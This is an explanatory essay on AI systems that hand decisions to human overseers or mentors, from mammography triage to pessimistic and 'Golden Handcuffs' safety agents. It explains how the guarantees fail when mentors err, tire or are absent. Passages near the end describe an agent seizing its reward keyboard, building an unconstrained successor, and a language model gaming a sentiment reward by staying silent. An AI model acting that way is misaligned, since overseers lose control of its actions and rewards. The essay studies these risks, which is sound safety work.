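# Fallible human overseers in AI designs that defer to humans

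## What it means for an AI system to defer to a human

An AI system defers when it hands a decision, or temporary control, to a human or to another decision-maker that its designers trust. Existing designs range from software that reads medical scans and sends the hard ones to a doctor to theoretical agents that let a person choose the next action in unfamiliar situations. The general term for the human is "overseer". Designers add an overseer because a person and a model together often make fewer errors than either would alone, and because a person can stop the system from making an irreparable mistake. In both cases the system passes on the decisions it is least fit to make, so the quality of the outcome depends on the overseer's judgment.

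Breast cancer screening is a clear example of deferral. In European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and around 97% of the scans are normal. In September 2026 Vara, a Berlin company, obtained a European certificate for software that reports clearly normal scans without a radiologist looking at them. Every other scan still goes to at least one radiologist, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. If the software scored a scan with a faint shadow somewhere between normal and suspicious, it would defer by placing the scan on the radiologist's list. The part of the system that decides when to defer is called the deferral rule, or the rejector in the technical literature.

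A model that decides some cases and defers to a doctor on the rest can improve on the doctor's results even if it is less accurate overall, as long as it does better on the cases it keeps. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), a study funded by Vara, simulated this arrangement on past German mammograms. At two sites whose scans had not been used in training, the model alone found 84.6% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist, and raised more false alarms. When the model kept only the scans it scored with high confidence and left the rest to the radiologist, the pair found 2.6 percentage points more cancers than the radiologist alone, with fewer false alarms, and the model correctly cleared 63% of scans by itself.

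That simulation used a radiologist's past decisions, made when easy and hard scans arrived mixed together. The result depends on the assumption that she would decide the same way if she saw only the hard ones. A Spanish trial, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), had working radiologists and tested both ways of reading in parallel on 31,301 women. When the software cleared the low-risk scans and radiologists read the others with AI support, their workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. This approach also recalled 14.8% more women for further checks, too many to pass the trial's test on recalls.

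Vara's product can also defer for a whole site. A monitoring system tracks each site's equipment, cancer detection and recall rates, and returns the site to full radiologist reading when the figures leave set limits. This fallback needs enough radiologists free to read everything when the software drifts, but the company's reason for automating is a shortage of radiologists.

### Deferring to whoever is more likely to be right

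Learning to defer means training a model together with a deferral rule that determines, case by case, whether the model or a human, called the expert, answers. The idea grew out of the reject option, which Chow studied in 1957 and 1970. A classifier with this option may decline to answer for a fixed penalty c, so it should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. The reject option does not model the person who then handles the case.

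*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) includes the human who receives the deferred cases in the model's training objective. It gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but is bad at detecting one unpigmented form. Under the reject option, the model would pass those cases to the doctor because it is unsure. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting that form, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

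Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem the form that most later work uses. Write x for the input, y for the correct answer, h(x) for the model's answer and m for the expert's. The deferral rule r(x) equals 1 when the case goes to the expert and 0 when the model keeps it. The team loss is

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} ]

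where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases. So L is the share of cases that the team gets wrong, whoever answered.

One of the two terms is always zero, which means that the best choice can be worked out separately for each input. If the model keeps x, its best answer is the likeliest class, and it errs with probability 1 − maxₖ P(y = k | x). If the expert takes x, the error probability is 1 − P(m = y | x). Taking the smaller of the two gives the optimal deferral rule:

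defer on x when P(m = y | x) ≥ maxₖ P(y = k | x)

The system should defer when the expert's chance of being right on input x is at least the model's highest class probability. The expert may have information that x leaves out, so she can be more accurate than even the best possible model of x. If each consultation carries a penalty c, it is subtracted from the expert's chance of being right. If the expert is never wrong, the system should therefore defer when 1 − c is at least the model's highest class probability, which is Chow's rule. The reject option is thus a special case of learning to defer in which the expert is perfect or, in the slightly more general theorem of Madras and colleagues, has the same expected loss on every case.

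In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so the system has to learn them. Mozannar and Sontag add a deferral output to an ordinary classifier and train it on examples that contain the input, the correct answer and the expert's answer. The training loss rewards deferral only on examples that the expert got right. They prove that, out of all possible functions, the one that minimizes this loss follows the optimal rule. The learned deferral rule is therefore an estimate based on the expert's past answers.

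Some invented numbers show what happens when the column goes out of date. Suppose a site sees 100 scans of each of three kinds, and the model's probabilities are accurate. The last two columns repeat the comparison for an expert who has become 12 points less accurate on all three kinds.

| Kind of scan | Model's highest class probability | Expert's accuracy in training data | Better choice | Expert's accuracy now | Better choice now |
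|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.97 | 0.93 | Model | 0.81 | Model |
| Dense tissue | 0.80 | 0.88 | Expert | 0.76 | Model |
| Rare lesion | 0.60 | 0.85 | Expert | 0.73 | Expert |

When the expert performs as she did in the training data, the team makes 3 + 12 + 15 = 30 errors in 300 scans. The model alone would make 63 and the expert alone 34. After the expert's decline, a system that still follows its old rule makes 3 + 24 + 27 = 54 errors. Sending her the dense-tissue scans is now a mistake, because the model would do better on them. Sending her the rare lesions is still right, because her 25-point lead there was larger than her 12-point decline.

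A system that switched the dense-tissue scans back to the model would make 50 errors. So 20 of the 24 extra errors come from having a weaker expert, and no deferral rule could have avoided them. The other 4 come from deferring wrongly, and that share grows as the expert's accuracy falls further. Once the fall exceeds 16.5 points, the old rule produces more errors than the model would make alone, and at 30 points it produces 90 against the model's 63. If the expert had instead become 5 points better, she would beat the model on clear scans, and it would be a mistake for the model to keep them. In all these cases the model's scores stay the same, so a rule based only on the scan can't reflect the change.

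### Deferring when the situation is new

The other family of designs comes from AI safety and mostly concerns agents, systems that take a series of actions in some environment. Its vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning:

- A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation.
- A reward is a number that the agent receives after each action and that its designers build it to accumulate.
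- A world-model is one hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions.
- The posterior is the probability that the agent assigns to each hypothesis after seeing the evidence. Two world-models that start at 50% each move to about 67% and 33% after an observation that the first made twice as likely as the second.

Most learning algorithms with proven performance work by trying everything, which is unsuitable when some errors are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent facing two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The agent cannot tell from experience which is which. The paper's solution is a mentor, a person or trusted policy that shows the right action when the agent queries it. The agent compares its situation with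 those it has met before and queries the mentor when it finds nothing similar.

An accuracy-based trigger for deferring needs a record of cases in which both the system and the human answered and someone later established the truth. A novelty-based trigger is meant for situations with no such record. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely its actions were to cause one. Without data on the human mentor's success, the designers assume the mentor's competence instead of having the system estimate it.

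Learned deferral rules and novelty rules fail on different cases. If the model recognizes a rare melanoma better than the doctor does, a learned rule trained on good data lets the model classify it, while a novelty rule sends it to the doctor because it is rare. If an input is unlike anything in the training data but the model happens to give one class a high probability, a learned rule that compares the model's accuracy with the doctor's lets the model answer, even though models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions, as Plaut's group notes in both papers. A novelty rule would send that input to the doctor.

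Some safety designs have the AI weigh a human's judgment against its own but still depend on the human being trustworthy. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent, which chooses the plan with the best worst-case outcome among the world-models it still finds plausible. It queries a human mentor when its estimate of the mentor's policy looks sufficiently more rewarding than its own cautious plan. The agent will probably not cause an event that has never happened before, but the mentor still might. Extending this guarantee to "no catastrophe" therefore requires, in the paper's words, that "we trust the mentor not to cause this catastrophe".

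Guarantees in this literature usually bound regret, the gap between how well a reference policy would have done and how well the agent did. The meaning of low regret depends on the reference policy. Plaut and colleagues use the mentor as the reference. If the mentor would get through a whole run without catastrophe 90% of the time and the agent manages 88%, the regret is 0.02. If the mentor manages 50% and the agent 48%, the regret is again 0.02, and the theorem is equally satisfied. Work on learning to defer typically measures regret against the best deferral rule available, so low regret there means that the system used its expert well.

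### The human is wrong, changes, or is not there

Research on learning to defer has dealt with three separate failures of the human, and each affects a different part of the optimal rule.

Learning to defer accounts for human error through the term P(m = y | x), the probability that the human's decision m is correct for input x. Madras and colleagues simulated decision-makers who were strongly biased, or whose accuracy varied between groups and was lower overall than the model's, and the deferring system was still more accurate, fairer, or both. However, the estimate does not reflect errors the expert makes on kinds of cases missing from the training record. Such cases are the norm in the safety designs, where the system asks the human because the case is unfamiliar.

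A human expert's reliability can change over time, but most work in the field assumes it is fixed, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) observe in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. Their counterexample is a radiologist who tires over a shift of ten hours or more and perhaps recovers after lunch. They write the probability that the expert is correct on input x as Pₜ(m = y | x), where t is time, so the system can defer to the expert on a scan at nine in the morning but leave the same scan to the model at noon. The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues also assumes that the mentor has a fixed policy.

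The last failure is that an expert, however accurate, may be unavailable. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) notes that clinicians work in shifts, and lets the set of experts who can be asked change over time. When the set is empty, the rule has nothing to compare. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of availability by assuming experts who are always right but have a queue. In its setup, each new hand-over delays later ones, and the system defers only when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of joining the queue. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a hand-over costs 0.1 while the queue is short, the system defers whenever the model's accuracy is below 90%. If a long backlog raises the hand-over cost to 0.5, the threshold drops to 50%, and the model answers the table's rare-lesion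 scans at 60% accuracy even though a perfect expert is on duty. The model also answers every case when the queue is full.

A classifier can always fall back on its own answer, though a poor one. An agent that queries because the situation is unfamiliar has no comparable fallback. In Plaut and colleagues' protocol, the mentor answers within the same time step, before the agent acts, and the protocol does not cover unanswered queries.

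## The pessimistic agent and its mentor

An agent that learns only by trial and error eventually makes every mistake it can. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* for agents that are certain to become optimal in any computable environment. Unless the true environment offers near-maximal reward forever, such an agent has to keep trying every course of action, because the next attempt might always pay off. Any event that stays possible therefore eventually happens. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to, and for a capable agent in the real world, losing that ability would mean being incapacitated.

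Their remedy is an agent named Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while, and defers more often when it expects to learn more. Because it has a finite amount to learn, its probability of deferring falls to zero in the long run, while its reward rises to at least the mentor's level. In a test on a ten-by-ten grid, where each cell had a one in five chance of holding a trap, the mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred in about 6.7% of steps and collected more reward than the mentor and than three agents that explored on their own. But only the exploration is safe, because on its own steps Mentee follows the plan with the highest expected reward, and a wrong generalization can still take it into a trap.

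Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also leaves exploration to a mentor, and it is cautious when it acts on its own.

### Weighing the worst case

The agent ranks its world-models, of which there may be infinitely many, by posterior probability. It takes models from the top of the ranking until their combined probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose, and ignores the rest. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic.

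A plan has a value in each world-model: the reward that the agent can expect from now on if it follows the plan and the model is true. Later rewards count for less. A reward k steps away has weight γᵏ, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1, and Cohen and Hutter scale the total so that every value lies between 0 and 1. The plan with the best worst case among the top world-models is then:

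chosen plan = argmax over π of [ min over ν in M_β of V(π, ν) ]

Here π is a plan, M_β is the set of top world-models and V(π, ν) is the value of plan π in world-model ν. With some invented numbers:

| World-model | Share of belief | Value of familiar plan | Value of new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An agent that maximized average reward would take the new plan, which scores 0.62 against 0.575 for the familiar plan. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.5 would also take it, because world-model A alone accounts for enough of the agent's belief. At β = 0.85 the agent also has to consider world-model B, in which the new plan earns almost nothing, so it keeps to the familiar plan, whose worst case is now 0.55.

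Before acting, the agent decides whether to query the mentor. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to how strongly it believes in them, and calculates the value X of letting that mentor act in that world. It queries if X is greater than Y + Z, where Y is the pessimistic value of its own plan and Z is a positive random number. For example, if Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, an agent with Y = 0.55 and X = 0.85 has a 15% chance of querying. The agent also queries under what Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition, when Y = 0 because every plan it could make earns nothing in at least one of the top world-models.

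They prove that the probability of a query goes to zero over time and that the value of the agent's policy reaches at least that of the mentor's. If some pair of a world-model and a mentor-model keeps a lasting share of the agent's belief and predicts more value than the agent's own policy earns, the query test keeps succeeding with at least some fixed probability. The mentor therefore keeps acting, and the agent observes the results. If the prediction is false, the pair loses its share of belief. If it is true, the top world-models come to make the same prediction, and the pessimistic policy does at least as well.

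The proof assumes that the agent's lists include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that real rewards stay above some small positive number. It does not give a time by which queries become rare. Cohen and Hutter would have liked finite bounds, but they explain that traps make regret bounds impossible in environments this general.

The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor from the present history onward. If the mentor has already steered into a trap, the agent meets the guarantee by doing as well as the mentor could from inside it. The mentor's policy may also depend on the whole history, so the assumptions allow a mentor who gets worse over the years, perhaps from lack of practice as queries become rare, as long as some policy on the agent's list describes the decline. The agent's guaranteed minimum then declines too.

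### Why the agent does not cause new events

An event, in Cohen and Hutter's sense, is any condition on the history up to and including the latest action. Take an agent that runs a chemical plant, and let E be the event that the latest action opened a vent and released toxic gas. Their safety theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that the agent, over its whole lifetime, never makes E happen for the first time:

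P(the agent never causes E first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / w_E

To define w_E, Cohen and Hutter construct a copy of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The agent's initial probability for this copy is w_E. The proof then has four steps.

1. The doomed copy is on the agent's list, provided that checking for E is not too hard. The designers set this limit by choosing a complexity class, a bound on the time and memory that world-models may use.
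2. As long as E has not happened, the copy and the true world make identical predictions. No observation can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes.
3. The probability of the true world moves up and down with the evidence but is unlikely ever to fall far. The chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its starting value, for example, is at most one in a hundred. The copy's probability moves in step, so a β close enough to 1 keeps the copy among the top world-models.
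4. With the copy among them, any plan that opens the vent now has a worst-case value of zero. If some other plan has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none has, the zero condition hands the decision to the mentor.

This can require a β very close to 1. If the doomed copy starts with a probability of one in a million and the designers accept a 1% chance of failure, β has to be at least 0.99999999. A period in which the mentor chooses every action lowers the requirement. Suppose such a period raises the probability of the true world from one in a thousand to one half, and E never happens in it. The copy's probability then rises from one in a million to one in two thousand, and a β of 0.999995 is enough to keep the chance of failure at 1%.

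The designers need only an upper limit on how hard E is to compute, not a description of E, because the agent's list then contains a doomed copy for every event up to that limit. Michael Cohen, presenting the agent of Cohen and Hutter on the AI Alignment Forum in February 2020, gave the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead." The theorem covers events that the next action brings about at once. Taking an action that makes E likely next year is also an event, but recognizing it may take far more computation, which may put it above the limit.

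### After the mentor's first mistake

The theorem makes an exception for the mentor's own actions, so a mentor who acts on a query may still open the vent. Even so, mentoring demands less of a person than supervising with a veto, because a mentor only has to refrain from dangerous actions, while a supervisor has to recognize them when the agent proposes them. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might never cause some complicated failure and yet be unable to recognize the steps that lead to it.

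That reasoning works better for elaborate disasters than for simple ones, because people sometimes press the wrong button by accident but don't carry out a forty-step plan that way. One of Cohen and Hutter's corollaries is that, as β approaches 1, the agent probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, where "never" means with probability exactly zero. An operator who opens the wrong vent once in a million shifts has a positive probability of opening it, so the corollary does not apply to that vent, and only the rule against going first still protects it.

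That rule no longer applies once the event has happened. Rohin Shah, commenting on Cohen's post, gave the example of a big red button, which the agent will probably never push unless it has seen the mentor push it. The rule lapses because the doomed copy predicts zero reward from the moment the vent opens. Real rewards are always positive, so the next reward refutes the copy and its probability falls to zero for good. If the mentor opens the vent by mistake even once, the theorem about E gives no assurance that the agent won't open it too.

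Whether the agent then opens the vent depends on the reward. If the reward falls after the leak, the agent learns to keep the vent shut. But if the reward counts only the plant's output, and opening the vent relieves pressure and speeds up production, the agent learns that opening it increases the reward. Pessimism was meant to protect against harms that the reward leaves out, and the mentor's mistake removes that protection when the reward doesn't penalize the harm.

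Some protection may survive a first opening, because "the vent opens for the second time" is also an event with its own doomed copy, as long as counting the openings stays within the complexity class. The condition takes longer to state, so a prior that favours simple worlds gives its copy a lower probability. Suppose the designers chose β = 0.99999999 to hold the risk of a first opening to 1%. If the second-opening copy has a prior probability of one in twenty million, the limit on the risk of a second opening is 20%. If its prior probability is one in a hundred million, the limit is 100% and guarantees nothing. The protection left after one mistake therefore depends on how much margin the designers left when they chose β, and they cannot check that margin for an event they cannot describe.

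### A penalty that never arrives

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the worst-case rule. Their agent maximizes expected reward averaged over all its world-models, and its caution comes from the reward scale. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the world-models may also predict a reward of −L, which never occurs in the real environment. L is a large number that the designers choose. After long experience of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel scheme and, by its own estimate, much to lose.

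One or more mentors stand by, either human operators or trusted AI policies. Two triggers hand control to them:

- The safety trigger fires when the agent's expected value for its own best plan is −1 or lower. A mentor then acts for one step.
- The random trigger fires with a probability η at each step, whatever the situation, and hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for H steps. The agent learns from these stretches what the mentors can do. Over time η falls and H grows.

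The safety trigger amounts to a threshold on the probability of disaster. If the agent gives probability p to receiving −L from now on, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, since it can earn no more than 1 otherwise. This bound is −1 or less whenever p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 199, a 1% chance of disaster is enough for the agent to call a mentor, and with L near two million, a one-in-a-million chance is enough.

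The agent's initial beliefs supply that probability. They cover every environment that a program can generate, and an environment's weight halves for each extra bit of its program. Some of these environments, the doom worlds, behave like the real one until a short program that reads the history stops, and give a reward of −L from then on. A program that stops when the vent first opens is short, but one that singles out an afternoon on which nothing distinctive happens is much longer. The doom worlds therefore have noticeable weight at moments that are easy to describe, and the safety trigger fires at those moments. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimizer, the part of the agent that maximizes reward, also avoids any action that would bring about such a moment.

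Their bound keeps count of how often E has happened. If the optimizer ever takes an action that causes E for the nth time, then

n · log²(n + 1) > L · 2^(−K(E) − C)

where the logarithm has base 2, K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that checks for E, and C is a constant that does not depend on E, L or n. For n = 1 the left side equals 1. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), the right side is at least 1 too, the inequality fails, and the optimizer never causes E first. Call this value of L the minimum. The right side is then simply L divided by the minimum, and the formula gives the number of times E must already have happened before the optimizer may cause it.

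| L as a multiple of the minimum | Earlier occurrences of E needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 36 |

When the multiple is 100, the left side is about 99 at n = 9 and about 120 at n = 10, so E must have happened nine times already. If L is at its minimum, a single mistake by a mentor removes the protection, as it can for the pessimistic agent. For the protection to survive one mistake, L has to be a little more than five times the minimum.

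The count includes every step at which the condition holds, whoever caused it, so the wording of an event matters. "The latest action opened the vent" counts once per opening, while "the vent is open" counts once for every step the vent stays open. With L at 100 times the minimum, a mentor who leaves the vent open for nine steps uses up the bound's protection against the vent being open, even though the condition about opening it has held only once.

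The bound improves on Cohen and Hutter's because it does not depend on how complex the true environment is, and because it holds with certainty for every history, where theirs holds with high probability. But it is harder to use, because the designers need an upper limit on K(E) and a value for C. A program written to detect the vent gives an upper limit on K(E), but for a catastrophe that nobody can specify, the designers have to guess.

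Adding a mentor can improve the agent's performance but make its protection less likely to last. Ebtekar and Cohen measure the agent's reward against the best of its mentors, provided the agent has a reasonable chance of picking that mentor. Their safety result lasts only until one of the mentors causes E. If five operators each have an independent 2% chance of opening the vent during their time on the job, the chance that at least one does so is 9.6%.

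### What the caution costs

Raising L buys tolerance of mistakes, and the price is more calls to the mentor. As long as real rewards never fall below zero, the expected number of steps on which the safety trigger fires, over the agent's entire life, is at most

L / (1 − γ) · ln(1 / w)

where w is the starting weight of the true environment. If a 100-bit program describes that environment, which would make it a toy, ln(1/w) is about 69. At γ = 0.9 the limit is then about 693 calls for each unit of L. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L needed to guard against it, and so doubles the limit. An event with K(E) + C = 20 needs an L of about a million, which allows up to 727 million safety calls. This is a ceiling, and the real number may be far lower, but the formula has no term for a mentor who fails to answer. Each call assumes that someone can take over within the step.

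The random trigger calls in the mentor at a more predictable rate. For their performance result, Ebtekar and Cohen set η = t^(−1/3) and H = ln t / (6(1 − γ)), where t is the step number. At step one million, η is 0.01, so the agent acts for about 100 steps between handovers. With γ = 0.9, each handover lasts about 23 steps, and the mentor's share of all steps, ηH / (1 + ηH), is roughly 19%. With γ = 0.99, the agent looks about ten times further ahead, each handover lasts about 230 steps, and the mentor's share is about 70%.

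Both shares shrink to zero as t grows, as the theorem implies, but they shrink slowly. At step one billion they are about 3% and 26%. An agent that takes one action per second reaches step one million in under twelve days and step one billion after nearly 32 years.

Mentors can also make mistakes during those handovers. Over the first million steps, the random trigger gives the mentors roughly 230,000 actions at γ = 0.9 and 750,000 at γ = 0.99. If a mentor accidentally opens the vent once in 100,000 actions, the expected number of openings is two or three at γ = 0.9 and seven or eight at γ = 0.99. L has to be about 22 times the minimum to withstand three openings, and about 100 times the minimum to withstand eight. The limit on safety calls grows by the same factor, and each safety call gives a mentor another chance to make a mistake.

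A random handover also gives a mentor control of the plant without warning, at an arbitrary time, and in whatever state the optimizer left it. The guarantee needs mentors who never cause a bad event, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave open how feasible that is when each mentor inherits the results of other policies' past actions. If a mentor causes a catastrophe that is simple to describe, the agent hands over control at once so that a mentor can limit the damage or shut the agent down. The algorithm lets any mentor do this, including the one who just made the mistake.

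### A ceiling set by the mentor

A design that treats everything new as dangerous also blocks good new things. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent won't achieve outcomes that take superhuman skill if no mentor can achieve them. They suggest that stronger or more adventurous mentors might help, if formal verification, meaning mathematical proof about how a program behaves, can establish that those mentors are safe. That could work for a mentor that is a program, but nobody can verify a human operator this way.

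The agent can still outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter give an example with a mentor who chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, in a world where heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time and so outperforms its mentor. It does this without trying anything new, by choosing the better of two familiar actions more often. Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that an agent with β = 0.99 should outperform people wherever people overlook patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. Cohen and Hutter think this happens very often.

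It is unclear whether an agent that is pessimistic enough to be safe could still do this. In the vent example the theorem required β = 0.99999999, and far fewer patterns are that certain. Cohen wrote in his post that an agent with a safe β "might never learn to be particularly superhuman," and Shah noted that it might end up always deferring. Cohen replies that much lower values of β may be enough in practice. He imagines an agent that is unsure whether its reward tracks its operators' satisfaction or the keys pressed on a certain keyboard. An ordinary reward maximizer that takes the keyboard theory seriously enough would try to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that still counts the satisfaction theory among its top world-models would predict that seizing the keyboard would make the operators unhappy and the worst-case reward low, so it would leave the keyboard alone. The paper presents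 this argument as informal and advises readers to demand more rigour from reassurance than from warnings.

Nobody can settle the question by building either agent. Cohen and Hutter's agent is tractable only with a very simple list of world-models, and the Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks approximate this kind of reasoning well enough that existing training methods can put the idea into practice. They say that only experiments will show whether some setting of L is safe and useful enough for real tasks.

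Developers of language models already use a related safeguard, penalizing the model during reinforcement learning for moving far from a base policy that imitates human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that this penalty can fail after an unprecedented event. A careful imitator cannot be sure what people would do then, so it leaves some probability on simple behaviours that no person would show, and an optimizer can amplify them with little penalty. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring. In the paper's experiment, a language model played a teacher whose reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. It learned to stay silent, because the student then stayed silent too and each empty reply earned a neutral 0.5.

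Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the human gives it, and uses the leftover probability to ask the human for help. If the human would never do something, then with high probability the optimizer never does it either. The guarantee fails if the human sometimes does it by accident. Cohen and colleagues say that no one yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently, that it could limit superhuman performance, and that humans may have to stay on hand to answer its requests.

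Even a perfect mentor may not be enough if the agent can build other agents. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that their agent might create a successor without the Golden Handcuffs. The safety trigger would still hand control of the original agent to a mentor, but the mentor might be unable to stop the successor.

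## Learners that ask for help in unfamiliar situations

The pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent decide when to call a mentor using calculations that no computer can do in full. Plaut and colleagues base the decision on how far the current input is from earlier ones. This is far easier to compute, but their theorems depend on detailed assumptions about the mentor.

### The chance of getting through the run

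In each round the agent sees an input x, such as an X-ray with a small spot. It either picks an action (ignore the spot, or call the patient back) or queries the mentor. The payoff μ(x, a) is the probability that action a causes no catastrophe in this round, given that none has happened so far. A catastrophe is any error that nobody can repair, such as a missed cancer or a crashed vehicle.

Multiplying the payoffs from all T rounds gives the chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. For example, payoffs of 0.99, 0.98 and 1 over three rounds give a chance of about 97%. This holds even if the rounds are not independent, because each payoff is conditional on no catastrophe in the earlier rounds.

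The agent never observes a payoff, and its only feedback is the mentor's action when it queries. Its regret is

regret = log(product of the mentor's payoffs) − log(product of the agent's payoffs)

A regret of 0.05 means that the agent's chance of getting through the run is about 95% of the mentor's. The logarithms keep the measure strict when the mentor is poor. If regret were the plain difference between the two chances, an agent certain to fail would score almost perfectly against a mentor with a 0.01% chance of getting through.

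In most work on online learning, where an agent has to perform well while it learns, the goal is only for average regret per round to go to zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds does well by that standard, which is fine for a program that chooses advertisements. Plaut and colleagues instead require total regret over the run to go to zero as runs get longer.

### Why rare queries fail

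Suppose the mentor never makes a mistake, and the agent queries in a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero as runs get longer. Plaut and colleagues proved that in the worst case such an agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to zero. If Q is the expected number of queries, the worst-case regret is at least of the order of

L · √(T / (Q + 1))

where L limits how quickly risk can change from one input to a similar one.

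In the proof, inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. That interval is divided into equal sections, and a coin toss decides which of two actions is right in each section. The right action is perfectly safe, while the wrong action is safe at the edges of the section and riskiest in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action in one section gives no information about the next. In a section where the agent has never asked for help, it can only guess, and it guesses wrong half the time.

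The proof sets the number of sections to the square root of Q × T, which is between the number of queries, Q, and the number of rounds, T. With Q sections, the agent could query once in each and know the right action everywhere. With T sections, it would guess almost everywhere, but each section would be so narrow that a wrong action would carry hardly any risk, and the total regret would stay near L/8 no matter how long the run is.

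With a million rounds, 10,000 queries and L = 1, there are 100,000 sections, and at least 90% of them never receive a query. The agent acts wrongly in about 450,000 rounds, at an average risk of one in 400,000 each time. Its chance of getting through the run is about 32%, while the mentor would certainly get through. With 100 million rounds and 100,000 queries, the agent's chance falls to about 2%.

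### Following a learned policy and checking for precedents

The impossible case depends on a mentor whose answers follow no pattern. The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching every possible way to assign one of two actions to each input. Rules of the form "call the patient back if the spot is larger than s millimetres" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule calls the patient back for the smaller of two spots but not the larger.

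A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are not concentrated in a few places. For arbitrary inputs, including ones an adversary picks, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. Even the spot-size rules have infinite Littlestone dimension.

In each round the algorithm works as follows:

1. Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, keeps a weight for each policy on a finite list that approximates the class. It draws one policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and that policy proposes an action.
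2. With a fixed probability p, the agent queries the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. The agent looks up its precedents, the stored queries on which the mentor took the proposed action. If the nearest one is further away than a set threshold, the agent queries the mentor, follows the answer and stores it as a new precedent.
4. If there was no query, the agent takes the proposed action.

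Hedge keeps the number of disagreements with the mentor low, and the distance check keeps each disagreement cheap. The second effect relies on local generalization, the assumption that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input:

| μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′) | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

If the mentor ignores a 3 mm spot, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot of the same density and position is probably safe too. The algorithm doesn't need to know L.

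The number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of input dimensions. For example, suppose T is a million rounds and the input is a single number between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the designers set the distance threshold at 0.0001 and p at 0.1. The agent disagrees with the mentor about 100 times, and each disagreement adds at most about 0.0001 to the regret, so the regret is about 0.01. The random checks in step 2 use about 100,000 queries, and unfamiliar inputs add about 10,000.

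With ten dimensions, covering the space with closely spaced precedents would take far too many queries, so the threshold has to be loose, about 0.27. A disagreement with the mentor can then do a lot of damage, so the agent must learn the mentor's policy well enough to disagree only about twice in the whole run. This takes about 720,000 queries, with the agent checking with the mentor in 72% of rounds. Even so, the regret is about 0.52, and the agent's chance of getting through the run is only about 60% of the mentor's.

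The missing factors are not small. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, and the query bound also contains the n-th power of the distance between the two inputs that are furthest apart. The figures therefore show how the number of queries grows with the number of dimensions, but they don't predict how many queries a real system would make.

### Irreversible moves and rewards

Most jobs require more than avoiding catastrophe. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward when its actions have lasting effects, while querying less and less often. Plaut and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper that it can. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the final version in 2026. They modeled the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the present state and the action. Some states may be impossible to leave, nobody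 resets the agent, and the agent may never see the same state twice.

Regret here compares two separate runs from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. If the mentor would take the path to lasting high reward and the agent takes the path to lasting low reward, the agent's regret grows at every later step. Under Cohen and Hutter's guarantee, by contrast, the low reward would not count against the agent once it was on that path.

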